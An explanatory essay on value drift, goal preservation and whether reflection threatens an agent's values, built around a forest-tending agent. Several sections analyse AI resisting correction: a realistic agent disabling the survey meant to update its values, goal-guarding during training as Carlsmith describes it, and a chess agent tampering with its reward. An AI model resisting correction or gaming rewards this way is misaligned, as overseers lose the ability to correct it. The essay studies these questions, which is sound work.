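# Reflection as a threat to an agent's current values

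## Reflection, final goals and value drift

In the theory of agents, reflection is an agent's examination of its own goals and reasoning. An agent is anything that has goals and chooses its actions to serve them, such as a person, a government department or a piece of software. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far this examination can reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* frames the dispute as whether the norms of practical reasoning help an agent to criticise its ends or only to choose means to them. Researchers in artificial intelligence came to the subject differently. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent that is part of the environment it acts on, and that has versatile enough ways of acting, could in principle change its own source code, and therefore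 its goals.

An agent may not know exactly what it wants, as is true of most people for at least some of their values. Such an agent seems to have a reason to find out before it does anything irreversible, and so a reason to gather the time and resources it needs to do so. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) formalizes this idea. Its theorems imply that, under broad conditions, a rational agent can expect to gain from refining its values if doing so takes a reasonable amount of time and resources. But the agent judges whether reflection is worthwhile by the same values it would be examining. If it reflects for long enough, those values may change, and it will then use the resources it gathered for something it does not currently want. So its current goals seem to give it a reason to reflect and also a reason to avoid reflecting.

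### The forest agent and its goals

An agent might, for example, be a program that looks after the forest in one valley for as long as the valley lasts, using a fleet of drones, a tree nursery and a budget. It "wants" something only in the sense that it picks its actions for their effect on that thing.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to a final goal. Häggström (2021) uses these standard definitions in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. The forest agent's final goal is a thriving forest in the valley. It also wants fences against deer, water in dry summers and money for seed, but it would give up any of these if the forest did better without them.

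Decision theorists write down final goals as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. When the agent is unsure what an action will bring about, it averages the numbers of the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability, and takes the action with the highest average. A crude utility function for the forest agent would be

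U = N + wS

where N is the number of living trees in the valley, S is the number of tree species, and w is the number of trees that one more species is worth to the agent. Suppose a fire clears the valley, and the agent can plant either 10,000 spruces or 6,000 trees of fifteen species. The spruces score 10,000 + w and the mixed wood scores 6,000 + 15w. The mixed wood wins once w is larger than 4,000/14, or about 286. An agent with a w of 100 plants spruce, and an agent with a w of 400 plants the mixed wood. They may agree on every fact about trees.

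The forest will outlast any one version of the program that tends it, so the agent also has to think about successors, which are later versions of itself or new agents that it builds to carry on its aims. The line between a later version and a new agent is less clear for software than for people. Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that advanced programs might copy themselves, swap memories and rebuild their own architecture, and suggests that it may sometimes make more sense to tell such agents apart by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. On that view, a forest program that runs on the same machines but now maximises timber sales is a different agent because its final goal has changed.

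### Reflection on means, on content and on ends

The forest agent can reflect on its means, such as whether seedlings survive better under a nurse crop of birch or whether the deer fence is worth its cost. When it learns that larch outlives spruce on thin soil, it changes its plans but not U. Häggström expects a very capable agent to do a lot of such reflection, because working out which instrumental goals serve a final goal is a hallmark of intelligence.

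The forest agent can also reflect on what its goal means. Its makers told it to care about "the forest" but gave no value for w, which leaves open whether it cares about the number of trees or the variety of species, and at what rate it trades one for the other. More data on seedlings will not answer this. In his dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, the philosopher Henry Richardson defended a method, drawn from Aristotle, of making a vague end specific by choosing the version that fits best with all of one's other ends. If the agent also cares about the valley's birds, and the birds need several kinds of tree, it has a reason to settle on a higher w.

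An agent that reflects on its ends goes further and asks whether to keep its goal. The forest agent might ask whether it should care about forests at all, or instead about the people downstream, who would like a reservoir where the trees stand. Richardson (1994) extended his account to final goals and argued that people can determine these rationally too. In a similar example from Häggström, a machine that exists to make paperclips begins to wonder whether preserving ecosystems might be the better goal. He is uncertain how often a very capable agent would ask itself such a question in ordinary circumstances, and he suspects that this depends on how its designers built it.

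Reflection on ends puts a goal at risk, since giving up the goal is one of the answers it allows. It is less clear whether reflection on content does. If some value of w was right for the agent all along, then working it out corrects the agent's opinion of its goal without changing the goal. But perhaps nothing in the agent determines w, and the reflection does. Two copies of the agent could then end up on opposite sides of 286, with neither having made a mistake, because one began by thinking about birds and the other about stored carbon.

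Reflection on means would be harmless to an agent's values if the agent kept its goals separate from its planning, but it may not be if the two are mixed. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls the goal-directedness of the first kind of agent "clean". He contrasts it with a "messy" kind, which emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, so that an observer has trouble telling final goals from subgoals, abilities or beliefs. He says he is not fully clear on the distinction, treats it as a matter of degree, and puts humans somewhere in the middle. In one of his illustrations, two people work on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted animal advocate who took the job to earn money for animal charities, and Fred is indifferent to animals and loves the work. Although they have the same general abilities, Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's values and skills are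 partly the same thing and his compassion affects how he handles the cages.

Suppose the forest agent is messy, and one of its habits is to leave fallen trunks where they lie. The habit might be a technique for raising seedlings, or it might be part of what the agent values in a forest. The agent reviews its techniques, finds that the trunks do nothing for seedlings, and clears them away. If the habit was part of its goal, the agent has lost a piece of that goal while reviewing only its means, and nothing in the review would have shown the agent this.

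A means can also become an end. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) call this intrinsification in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, and use money as an example. People first want money for what it buys, and some go on to want more of it without having anything in mind to buy. Hendrycks et al. suggest this probably happens because having money so often coincides with getting what one wants that the brain comes to treat money itself as rewarding. They think something similar could happen to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, though they call this part of their work speculative. A forest agent that had spent decades perfecting its fences might come to want fences for their own sake, even around slopes where nothing grows.

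Long projects may also lead an agent to reflect on its final goals. *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment*, a post on AI safety, says that work over long horizons requires a capability it calls "stepping back". It raises the concern that this capability could be a serious obstacle for any alignment method that does not aim for goals that hold up under reflection on values. In the forest example, an agent that stops to ask why it is mending a fence can go on to ask why the seedlings matter, and then why the forest does.

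### Drift and endorsed change

Value drift, in the sense relevant to this puzzle, is a change in an agent's final goals that the agent would not endorse given its current goals. If a damaged memory chip lowers the forest agent's w from 400 to 100, that is drift. It is also drift if a logging firm causes the same change by feeding the agent slanted reports for ten years, even if the agent ends up content with its new w. Its later contentment does not count because the definition assesses the change by the agent's earlier goals.

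Some changes pass that test. Bostrom describes people who do not especially like children but decide to have one, predicting that they will come to love it for its own sake. They may already have a final goal of becoming someone who cares about another person like that, in which case the change serves their present goals. The forest agent could also be built with a goal that includes becoming a better steward. An agent that wants only to maximise U, with w fixed, has no goal about its own goals and would endorse far fewer changes.

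Bostrom separates both cases from a change of belief about one's goals. He observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, and thinks this may often be because they do not know precisely what their values are. They want their beliefs about their values to improve as they learn about themselves. An agent that believed its w was 100 and then learned it had always been 400 has changed its belief but kept its goal. To an observer this can look exactly like drift, since either way the agent stops planting spruce and plants something else.

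Much of the literature uses "value drift" more loosely. *Value drift*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, covers any change in the values of an individual or a community, and notes that a change may be desirable because people can grow wiser. It also gives the example of talking with a future self who has moved to the opposite end of the political spectrum, which would repel some people. The entry of the same name on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, covers changes in the values of a person or an AI system and adds that these changes are often unintended.

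Experimenters tend to follow the loose usage because it is easier to measure. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played personas with assigned values, and the researchers scored each persona's position on a five-point scale. They counted a persona as having drifted if its position over all its conversations differed from its position in the first two. On the stricter of their two criteria, 1.9% of personas drifted when the model was GPT-4o and 6.4% when it was Gemma-4-E4B. Those figures would include a persona that changed its mind after hearing a good argument as well as one that lost track of its assigned values. *Value Drifts* (2025) applies the term to changes in a model's values during training, which can happen without the model examining anything.

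Telling good changes from bad ones requires a standard of what is better. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes this point and looks for the standard in theories that judge an improvement from the perspective of the valuer or of a moral community. Defining drift by the agent's present goals also chooses a standard, and that choice is open to dispute. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) reviews the philosophical debate. Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that anyone can be rational about a "big decision" that changes the self, because the decision also changes the basis on which the person would judge it. Richard Pettigrew proposed instead that a person take a weighted average of the utility functions of their different selves. Under his proposal, the forest agent's later w would count in the decision that produces it.

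Bostrom uses the term "goal-content integrity" for the instrumental aim of keeping one's final goals unchanged. He thinks most agents would have this aim because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal later. The aim covers only final goals, so the forest agent can repeatedly change its mind about fences without losing goal-content integrity.

### Where drift might come from

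Writers on the subject suspect open-ended reflection, a new understanding of the world, and growth in the agent's abilities.

Open-ended reflection has no fixed question or stopping point. A review of tree-planting methods ends when the survival figures are in, but a review of whether forests matter has no such endpoint, and the longer it continues, the more of the agent's starting values it can call into question.

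An ontological shift is a change in the concepts an agent uses to describe the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, observed that a goal stated in the old concepts may have no clear meaning in the new ones. The forest agent might learn that a stand of aspens it had counted as thousands of trees is one organism with one root system, and then it no longer knows what N is. A change in the world can cause similar problems. According to *Value drift threat models*, drift occurs when an agent extends its values to strange situations on some basis other than the endorsement of its current values, and a rapid and permanent change of environment is enough to cause it.

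Growth in capability may cause value drift because an agent usually becomes more able by modifying itself, learning, or building a more able successor, and any of these can alter goals along with skills. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the adaptability that makes AI systems useful also allows their goals to change. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) is a mathematical study of agents that reason imperfectly and can rewrite themselves at any time. It suggests, as one interpretation of its results, that values can drift even when the error at every step is bounded. If each of a hundred upgrades lowered the forest agent's w by a little more than one, w would fall from 400 to below 286, and the agent would plant spruce after the next fire.

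## Why an agent would protect its present goals

A forest agent with w at 400 wants a mixed wood in the valley. If it could see its w drifting below 286, it would have a reason to stop the drift, because a successor with a w of 250 would plant spruce there. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that the same holds for almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems, whatever their goals, and that they will therefore protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a "drive", a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom restated the argument in 2012 and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and points out that nobody would normally speak of a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one serves most people's goals.

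### The premises

The argument starts from an agent whose final goal concerns the future. It assumes that the agent's later choices will follow whatever goals it has by then, and that an agent with a different goal is less likely to achieve the present one. The agent therefore has an instrumental reason, now, to prevent changes to its final goal. It can have this reason without feeling attached to the goal, as long as it wants the mixed wood and recognizes that a successor who wants something else probably won't plant one.

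Each premise can fail. An agent that cared only about the number of trees standing tonight would lose nothing by accepting a new goal that takes effect tomorrow. If the forest agent is about to hand the valley over permanently to people it cannot influence, its later goals will not affect the forest. Some changes of goal do not change behaviour. After the fire, the agent would choose the same mixed wood with a w of 300 as with a w of 400, so that decision gives it no reason to resist the change.

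In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro explains why he expects self-improving systems to be especially careful about changes to their goals. An agent that makes its own algorithms faster benefits for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong incentive to rewrite itself. But if a rewrite subtly changes its goals, the agent will behave badly, by the standard of its present goals, for the rest of its existence. His example is an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. The agent would then actively work against its old goal.

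*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to a paper by Totschnig, argues that an agent never chooses an action that would alter its utility function, provided it cares purely about maximising that function and is intelligent enough to predict the change. Few people come close to caring purely about maximising a utility function, which may be one reason why the argument sounds odd when applied to human lives.

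According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Protecting their present goals is one of these means, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, lists desire preservation alongside self-preservation, self-improvement and resource acquisition. Sharadin objects that Bostrom's case for the thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and accounts based on fit, and argues that accepting either kind undermines the support for instrumental convergence. In the forest example, it is fairly clear what the agent should compare, because a w of 400 and a w of 250 lead to different woods after a fire. If an agent has a vaguer goal, or thousands of possible successors, it is less clear which successors would promote the goal and compared with what.

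### When an agent would change its goal anyway

Omohundro's talk describes three unusual cases in which an agent would not want to preserve its utility function, all of which arise because the function is physically stored inside the agent. In the first, the utility function refers to itself. If it counts how long the stored function has the value zero, for example, the agent scores best by overwriting that function. In the second, part of the function takes up a lot of storage, and the agent might delete that part if it believes it will never use it. The forest agent could delete a clause about beavers once it was sure that no beaver would ever return to the valley. The third, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, comes from game theory. An agent can deter its rivals by adding to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm the agent itself, and letting them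 see the change.

Bostrom extends the point about rivals to partners. An agent may miss out on good deals if nobody trusts it to keep its word, so it might adopt keeping past commitments as a final goal and let others verify the change. Others may also simply prefer that the agent have certain goals, and the agent may change its goals to please or frustrate them.

In an example from Häggström, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps a machine whose only goal is to maximise paperclips. The captor can read the machine's source code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across. If the machine obeys, the captor will make and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that the threat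 works whether the machine evaluates an action by its effects, as causal decision theory recommends, or by what the action is evidence for, as evidential decision theory does. The threat seems not to work under functional decision theory, a newer and controversial approach whose proponents were partly motivated by wanting agents that are immune to this sort of blackmail.

The machine's change of goal is real, since afterwards it wants ecosystems and will not go back to paperclips when its captor is not looking. But it decided to change on the basis of its old goal. The agent that takes up revenge and the agent that deletes its clause about beavers also decided this way, and none of the three came to think that its goal was mistaken.

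The argument for goal protection applies most clearly to an agent that already has a consistent goal. An agent with incoherent preferences may have to change them to become consistent. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles and wastes time and energy. He argues that a self-improving system would find and remove such flaws in itself until it behaved as if it had a single utility function, which it would then protect. But to break the circle, the traveller has to give up at least one of the three preferences, and the preferences don't determine which one. Bostrom also allows that people might want to change some of their final goals to make them more consistent.

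### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues put the argument into mathematical form and found that it depends on how the agent values the future. At each step, their agent acts in the world and chooses its utility function for the next step, which may be the one it already has. A utility function gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up its expected scores over all later steps, with later steps counting for less. Each step has γ times the weight of the one before, where γ is less than 1.

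Suppose u_t is the agent's utility function at step t and h_t is everything that has happened up to and including that step. The paper compares three kinds of agent, which rate an action by different sums:

Hedonistic: E_same[u_{t+1}(h_t) + γu_{t+2}(h_{t+1}) + γ²u_{t+3}(h_{t+2}) + …]

Ignorant: E_same[u_t(h_t) + γu_t(h_{t+1}) + γ²u_t(h_{t+2}) + …]

Realistic: E_new[u_t(h_t) + γu_t(h_{t+1}) + γ²u_t(h_{t+2}) + …]

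E is the average over possible futures, weighted by probability. With E_same, the agent predicts these futures as if it will keep choosing actions the way it does now, even if it modifies itself. With E_new, it correctly predicts that a modified successor will choose actions using the successor's own utility function. The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, while the ignorant and realistic agents score every step by the function they have now.

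In the forest example, suppose that just before the replanting someone offers each agent an update that would lower its w from 400 to 250. The realistic agent predicts that its successor would plant spruce. It refuses because, by its present w, the spruces are worth 10,400 and the mixed wood 12,000. The ignorant agent also uses its present w, but it assumes that it will plant the mixed wood either way. It expects 12,000 with or without the update, so it is indifferent and may accept. The hedonistic agent refuses because its best possible score would fall from 12,000 to 10,250. But it would accept a w of 1,000, since the same mixed wood would then score 21,000. It would like even more a function that gives the top score to everything, including a bare hillside.

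Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. The hedonistic agent's optimal choice is to switch to a utility function that always returns 1. They warn that this agent could end up caring only about surviving to enjoy its scores, and might then be hard to stop. The ignorant agent's expected score does not depend on which self-modification it makes, so it may damage itself.

If the realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it provably also acts optimally by the original utility function. The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act badly, by the original standard, after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, this successor has a lower expected score than one that would act well whatever happened. The agent therefore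 does not choose it, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent can still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster. It could also install a successor that would behave badly in situations that will never arise.

This confirms Omohundro's argument for one kind of agent, the realistic agent. The paper describes that agent's good performance as nearly tautological, because the definition already has the agent predict the future correctly and judge it by its original goal. The result does not show that a given intelligent system would be a realistic agent, and the paper warns that designers who neglect self-modification are likely to build one of the other two kinds.

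Keeping a utility function also does not guarantee that the agent will do what its designers intended. In one of the paper's examples, a program plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it change its own utility function. A realistic version would leave the function alone, because a successor that was content with any result would win fewer games. But the theorem does not rule out tampering with the chessboard program so that it reports a win. Omohundro describes a similar problem with a chess robot that keeps a count of its victories. If its goal is to maximize the count, it can raise the count directly without changing its goal, but doing so would not help a robot whose goal is to win games.

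Goal protection can even prevent an agent from learning what its designers want. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers specified its utility function badly. If the designers meant it to learn values by letting its utility function change with experience, it will want to rewrite itself into an agent that does not learn. Suppose the forest agent's makers set w to 400 and program it to adjust w every year after a survey of the villagers. A realistic agent would disable the survey, because changing w can only make its planting worse as judged by a w of 400. Suppose instead that the agent's goal is to grow whatever forest the villagers most want. This agent might plant the same trees in its first year, but it has good reason to keep the survey running, because its goal never changes and the survey is evidence about how to meet it.

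### The timing problem

Everitt and colleagues include the use of the present goal in their definition of a realistic agent. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), deny that rationality requires an agent to use its present goal. They distinguish ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for reasons, from means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality in nearly the same words they use to define means-rationality. Omohundro and Bostrom want their conclusion to hold for agents with any ends at all, so they can appeal only to means-rationality.

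According to Southan and colleagues, an agent that abandons its goal never violates means-rationality. Suppose the forest agent gives up its goal in autumn and the replanting was due in spring. In autumn it has not yet failed to plant anything, and by spring it no longer has a goal that planting would serve. It therefore never fails to do what a goal requires while it still has that goal. Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent better at achieving it. They only deny that giving one up is irrational, and they make no prediction about what agents will do.

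Philosophers have long debated a related point about ordinary intentions. Someone who intends to run a marathon but never trains can remove the conflict between end and means by training or by giving up the marathon. Means-rationality does not obviously favour training. Raz, in *Instrumental Rationality*, argues that having a goal does not provide a reason, although having a worthwhile goal can affect the reasons a person has. If he is right, merely having its goal gives the forest agent no reason to keep it.

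One objection is that the agent still wants the mixed wood in autumn, and knows that the wood will not get planted unless it keeps wanting it. Burning its seed in autumn would have been irrational, and giving up the goal prevents the planting just as surely. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures that it will later lack a means it needs. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent then never fails at a goal it still has.

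This reply seems to put the irrationality in the wrong place. An agent can choose well and still fail through bad luck, so failing to reach a goal does not make it irrational. Leaving out a means that one knows to be necessary is irrational, and the forest agent does this in autumn, while it still has the goal. Its goal is also for the valley to have a mixed wood whether or not the agent goes on wanting one.

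There may be a deeper disagreement about what a goal is. Let V_t be the agent's values at time t and s_t the state of the world. An agent could maximise V_0(s_0) + V_0(s_1) + V_0(s_2) + …, which judges every state by the values it has at the start. Or it could maximise V_0(s_0) + V_1(s_1) + V_2(s_2) + …, which judges each state by the values it has at the time. The delay objection is decisive if the agent is of the first kind. An agent of the second kind would not only abandon its goal but also want to acquire goals that are very easy to meet, much like the hedonistic agent. Southan and colleagues do not have such an agent in mind, since they argue that giving up a goal leaves nothing unsatisfied, not that it satisfies anything. Still, their argument works best if an agent's goal gives it no stake in what happens after the goal is gone.

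Perhaps people are likely to build agents that care about distant results, because human values mostly work this way and because such agents are useful. But then the case for goal protection depends on what kinds of agents exist, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted it to follow from intelligence alone.

### Whether a very intelligent agent would see its goal as mistaken

In a 2021 paper that Häggström answers, Müller and Cannon argue that a superintelligent agent would change its goals for a different reason. A superintelligence is usually defined as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually every domain of interest, and ethical reasoning is one of those domains. On their argument, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would therefore work out that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong and would adopt a better goal. They say that anyone who disagrees must hold that such an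 agent could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would never revise them after reflecting, or would revise them but not act on the revision.

Häggström rejects two of these options quickly. An agent that could not reflect on its goals would not be superintelligent, and an agent that revised its goals without acting on them would not really have revised them, because an AI's goals are by definition what it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often such an agent would reflect. His main claim is that it would rarely or never revise its final goal afterwards, except in game-theoretic cases such as the kidnapping. Suppose something prompts the machine to ask whether ecosystem preservation would be a better goal than paperclips. To answer, it needs a standard for comparing goals. It has not changed its goal yet, so it compares the two by how many paperclips each would lead to.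 In most situations the paperclip goal would lead to more, so the machine keeps it.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above this narrow standard. Häggström answered that a machine which did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been something like maximising paperclips until it found a worthier aim, by some more basic measure of worth. This answer keeps the argument consistent. But if any agent that revises its goal on reflection never had that goal, Häggström's conclusion is true by definition for paperclip maximisers, and the open question is how many real agents are paperclip maximisers in this strict sense. This would be hard to tell from outside, because a machine with the strict goal and one with the provisional goal would both make paperclips, perhaps for years, until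 the second found an aim it judged worthier.

Häggström also denies that revising one's goals is a sign of intelligence. Müller and Cannon had suggested that a superintelligence trained to win at Go ought to arrive at thoughts such as "killing all humans has negative utility". He replies that the machine can consider this sentence as well as any human can, but if "utility" means games of Go won, the sentence is false, and a very intelligent machine is good at rejecting false sentences. He thinks people change their goals more easily partly because they do not clearly know their final goals, if they have any. They try out one aim after another, and other people can influence them fairly easily.

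The reply depends on "utility" meaning what the machine cares about. If there are objective moral facts, the machine might discover them, and Häggström grants that moral realism leaves some issues in his argument unsettled. Bostrom considers the stronger possibility that moral facts motivate any fully rational agent that understands them. He thinks that even then an agent could predict and plan extremely well but lack whatever faculty it takes to understand such facts fully. This shows that an intelligent agent could keep its goal, but not that every such agent would.

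### How much change an agent might tolerate

Most of these arguments compare an unchanged goal with one that has changed completely. Carlsmith considers smaller changes in his discussion of AI models in training. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters towards whatever earns more reward. A model that cares about what happens after training might perform well in the hope that training will then leave its goals unchanged, so that it can pursue them later. He calls this the classic goal-guarding story. The plan makes sense only if the model's goals after training are close enough to its present ones that it would now want them achieved.

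The extreme version of this story, which Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, is that a model's goals stop changing once it performs well on purpose, because changing them would no longer earn extra reward. Carlsmith doubts this. He imagines a long-lived altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to spend as he likes. After every brick, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain, reinforcing whatever he did when the stacking went better than expected. If his values were separate from the rest of his mind, he could protect them by stacking as well as possible. Carlsmith finds it more plausible that he would come to love good brickwork and be revolted by bricks out of place.

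Carlsmith adds a problem that Katja Grace pointed out to him. A model that performs well so that it can make paperclips later gets the same reward as one that performs well so that it can make staples later. Training therefore doesn't favor either goal, and the model's goal could drift from paperclips to staples. Carlsmith guesses that the model would not bother with the plan if it knew this would happen.

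Carlsmith also considers a looser version, in which the agent's goals keep changing a little and the agent accepts this. These changes might not matter to it. If its true values are whatever it would settle on after an ideal process of reflection, small changes along the way may not affect the result, although Carlsmith thinks this view of values is more problematic than people often realise. People also seem fairly relaxed about the small changes that come from new books and friendships, but Carlsmith admits that he has not explained why, so it is unclear whether the comparison applies to AI models.

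An agent might also care about the differences between its goals and a successor's, but not enough to refuse the successor. A paperclip maximiser would rather not have a successor that wanted only blue paperclips and had to spend resources on paint, but it would still much prefer that successor to most other agents. Similarly, suppose an upgrade would let the forest agent plant 20% more trees but lower its w to 250. After a fire, the upgraded agent would plant 12,000 spruces, which the present agent values at 12,400. Without the upgrade it would plant the mixed wood, which it values at 12,000, so it accepts the upgrade. It would have preferred an upgrade that left w alone, because then it would have planted 7,200 trees of fifteen species, worth 13,200. If the upgrade added only 10% more trees, the spruces would be worth 11,400 and the agent would refuse.

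These discounts may not stay small. Carlsmith notes that they fit badly with the common view that slightly different goals lead to very different outcomes when a powerful agent pursues them hard. He also thinks some changes would clearly defeat the purpose, such as the altruist leaving the desert caring only about bricks. But an agent may tolerate considerable change when its alternatives are worse. If the altruist was already trapped in the desert, and a failed escape would lead the machine to alter him even more, he might do best to keep stacking.

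### From refusing a new goal to avoiding reflection

The case for goal protection is clearest when the agent knows which new goal it would get. In the model by Everitt and colleagues, the agent picks its next utility function from a set and knows what the choice will do. They describe agents that have to learn the consequences of modifying themselves as an important next step to study. Reflection is closer to that situation, because an agent that starts to ask whether forests matter cannot know beforehand which goal it will end up with. So even if it would refuse any particular replacement for its goal, it does not follow that it should refuse to reflect. That conclusion also requires that reflection be likely to replace its goal with one it would not now endorse, and likely enough to outweigh what it could gain by examining its values.

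Omohundro and Bostrom do not argue for this premise, and Omohundro expects goal-protecting agents to do some reflecting. He notes that designers may have buried a system's goals in a complicated algorithm. If the system expects its future versions to rewrite themselves to serve its present goals, it "had better make very clear what those present goals are." A forest agent that follows this advice will settle the value of w before it upgrades itself. If nothing in the agent determined w beforehand, its effort to protect the goal decides between spruce and the mixed wood.

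Häggström's paperclip maximiser also gives the premise little support. It examines its final goal, judges the alternatives by how many paperclips they would yield, and usually ends up where it began. Such an agent can reflect on its ends with little danger, but also little benefit. Reflection threatens an agent whose standard for judging goals can change as it reflects. This might happen to a messy agent, whose values and habits of thought are partly the same thing, or to an agent that reasons badly. It might also happen to any agent that can understand moral facts, if there are such facts and they motivate whoever understands them. An agent that suspected this about itself could have a copy do the reflecting and then judge the copy's conclusions by its own present goal. But to judge them, it would have to consider the copy's arguments, which are the same ones it was worried about.

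## When examining one's values is worth the cost

Refusing to reflect is also risky, because the agent may act on a mistaken idea of what it wants. Whether it should accept the risks of reflection depends on how much it could gain. Decision theorists have a good answer to a similar question, how much an agent gains by learning about the world. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will use it well. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

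### Learning about the world

Suppose the forest agent has to replant a burnt slope with a single species, and the soil is equally likely to be deep or thin. If it plants spruce, 10,000 trees will survive on deep soil but only 2,000 on thin soil. If it plants larch, 7,000 will survive on either. Without a survey, the agent plants larch, because spruce averages only 6,000. With a survey, it plants spruce on deep soil and larch on thin soil, and averages 8,500. The survey adds an average of 1,500 surviving trees, so the agent should order one if it costs less than those trees are worth.

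Good's proof compares two quantities. If e stands for a possible result of the survey and a for an action, they are

Without the survey: max over a of Σ P(e) × (expected utility of a, given e)

With the survey: Σ P(e) × max over a of (expected utility of a, given e)

where Σ adds up over all the possible results. The second quantity is never lower, because whatever the survey finds, the agent can still do what it would have done without it. It is higher only if some result would lead the agent to a better action. If 11,000 larches survived on either soil, the agent would plant larch in any case and the survey would be worthless.

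Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, gives four conditions that together guarantee Good's result. Collecting the evidence must carry no penalty and leave the agent with the same options. The agent must have consistent probabilities and choose whatever has the highest expected utility at the time. Its decision to look must not be evidence about something it does not cause. For example, if the forest agent's makers had built it to order surveys mainly in valleys with poor soil, its wish for a survey would be evidence that the soil was poor. The agent must also trust the opinions it will have after seeing the evidence.

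Good's result can fail if other people respond to what the agent learns. For example, a seed merchant who hears that the soil is deep might raise the price of spruce. The result can also fail if the agent's beliefs or desires are imprecise. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not carry over to such agents under the plausible existing theories of how they should choose. The forest agent's makers never gave it a value for w. Good's reasoning applies if the agent assigns a probability to each possible w, since it can then calculate an average, but the agent has no such guarantee if it regards every w between 100 and 400 as equally acceptable and assigns no probabilities.

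### Learning about one's values

Good's agent may be unsure about the soil, but it knows how much it values every outcome. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* extends the result to an agent that has not yet worked out some of its values. The model uses the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which treats actions, states of the world and results as propositions, each with a probability and a utility. An agent refines its values by distinguishing two previously unconsidered ways of carrying out one of its options and deciding how much it values each.

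The forest agent, for example, may think of "plant a mixed wood" as a single option worth 12,000. It has never considered whether it cares if the species are planted in separate blocks or mingled together. It expects that on reflection it would value one arrangement at 14,000 and the other at 10,000, but it has no idea which. If it ordered a mixed wood without thinking about this, it would be equally likely to get either. By thinking first, it can order the better one and gain 2,000 on average.

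In general, let U₀ be the value of an option before reflection. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values of its two versions after reflection, and let q be the probability of getting the first version if the agent does not choose between them. The theorem assumes that

U₀ = E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂]

and concludes that

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > U₀

where E is the average over everything that reflection might reveal. The conclusion follows because the larger of two unequal numbers is always greater than a weighted average of them.

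The theorem also needs the following assumptions:

- The option is one that the agent currently rates best, or joint best.
- The agent gives some probability to finding that the two versions differ in value.
- It is certain that neither version will turn out to have zero probability.
- Once it has distinguished the versions, it can choose between them.
- Reflection costs nothing.

The equation for U₀, the paper's refinement reflection principle, is the assumption that excludes reflection the agent expects to mislead it. It requires the agent's present valuation of an option to equal the average valuation it expects to have after reflecting. Suppose the forest agent values a mixed wood at 12,000, but knows that a logging firm will feed it slanted reports while it reflects and expects to end up valuing the wood at 9,000 on average. The equation is then false, so the theorem gives the agent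 no reason to reflect.

A further theorem assumes that each round of reflection has a fixed cost and that the expected gain shrinks toward zero from one round to the next. The agent should then continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least its cost. If the forest agent expected gains of 2,000, 900 and 400 from successive rounds, and each round cost 500, it should reflect twice, for an expected net gain of 1,900. Without costs, it would have reason to keep reflecting as long as it expected to find new distinctions that mattered to it.

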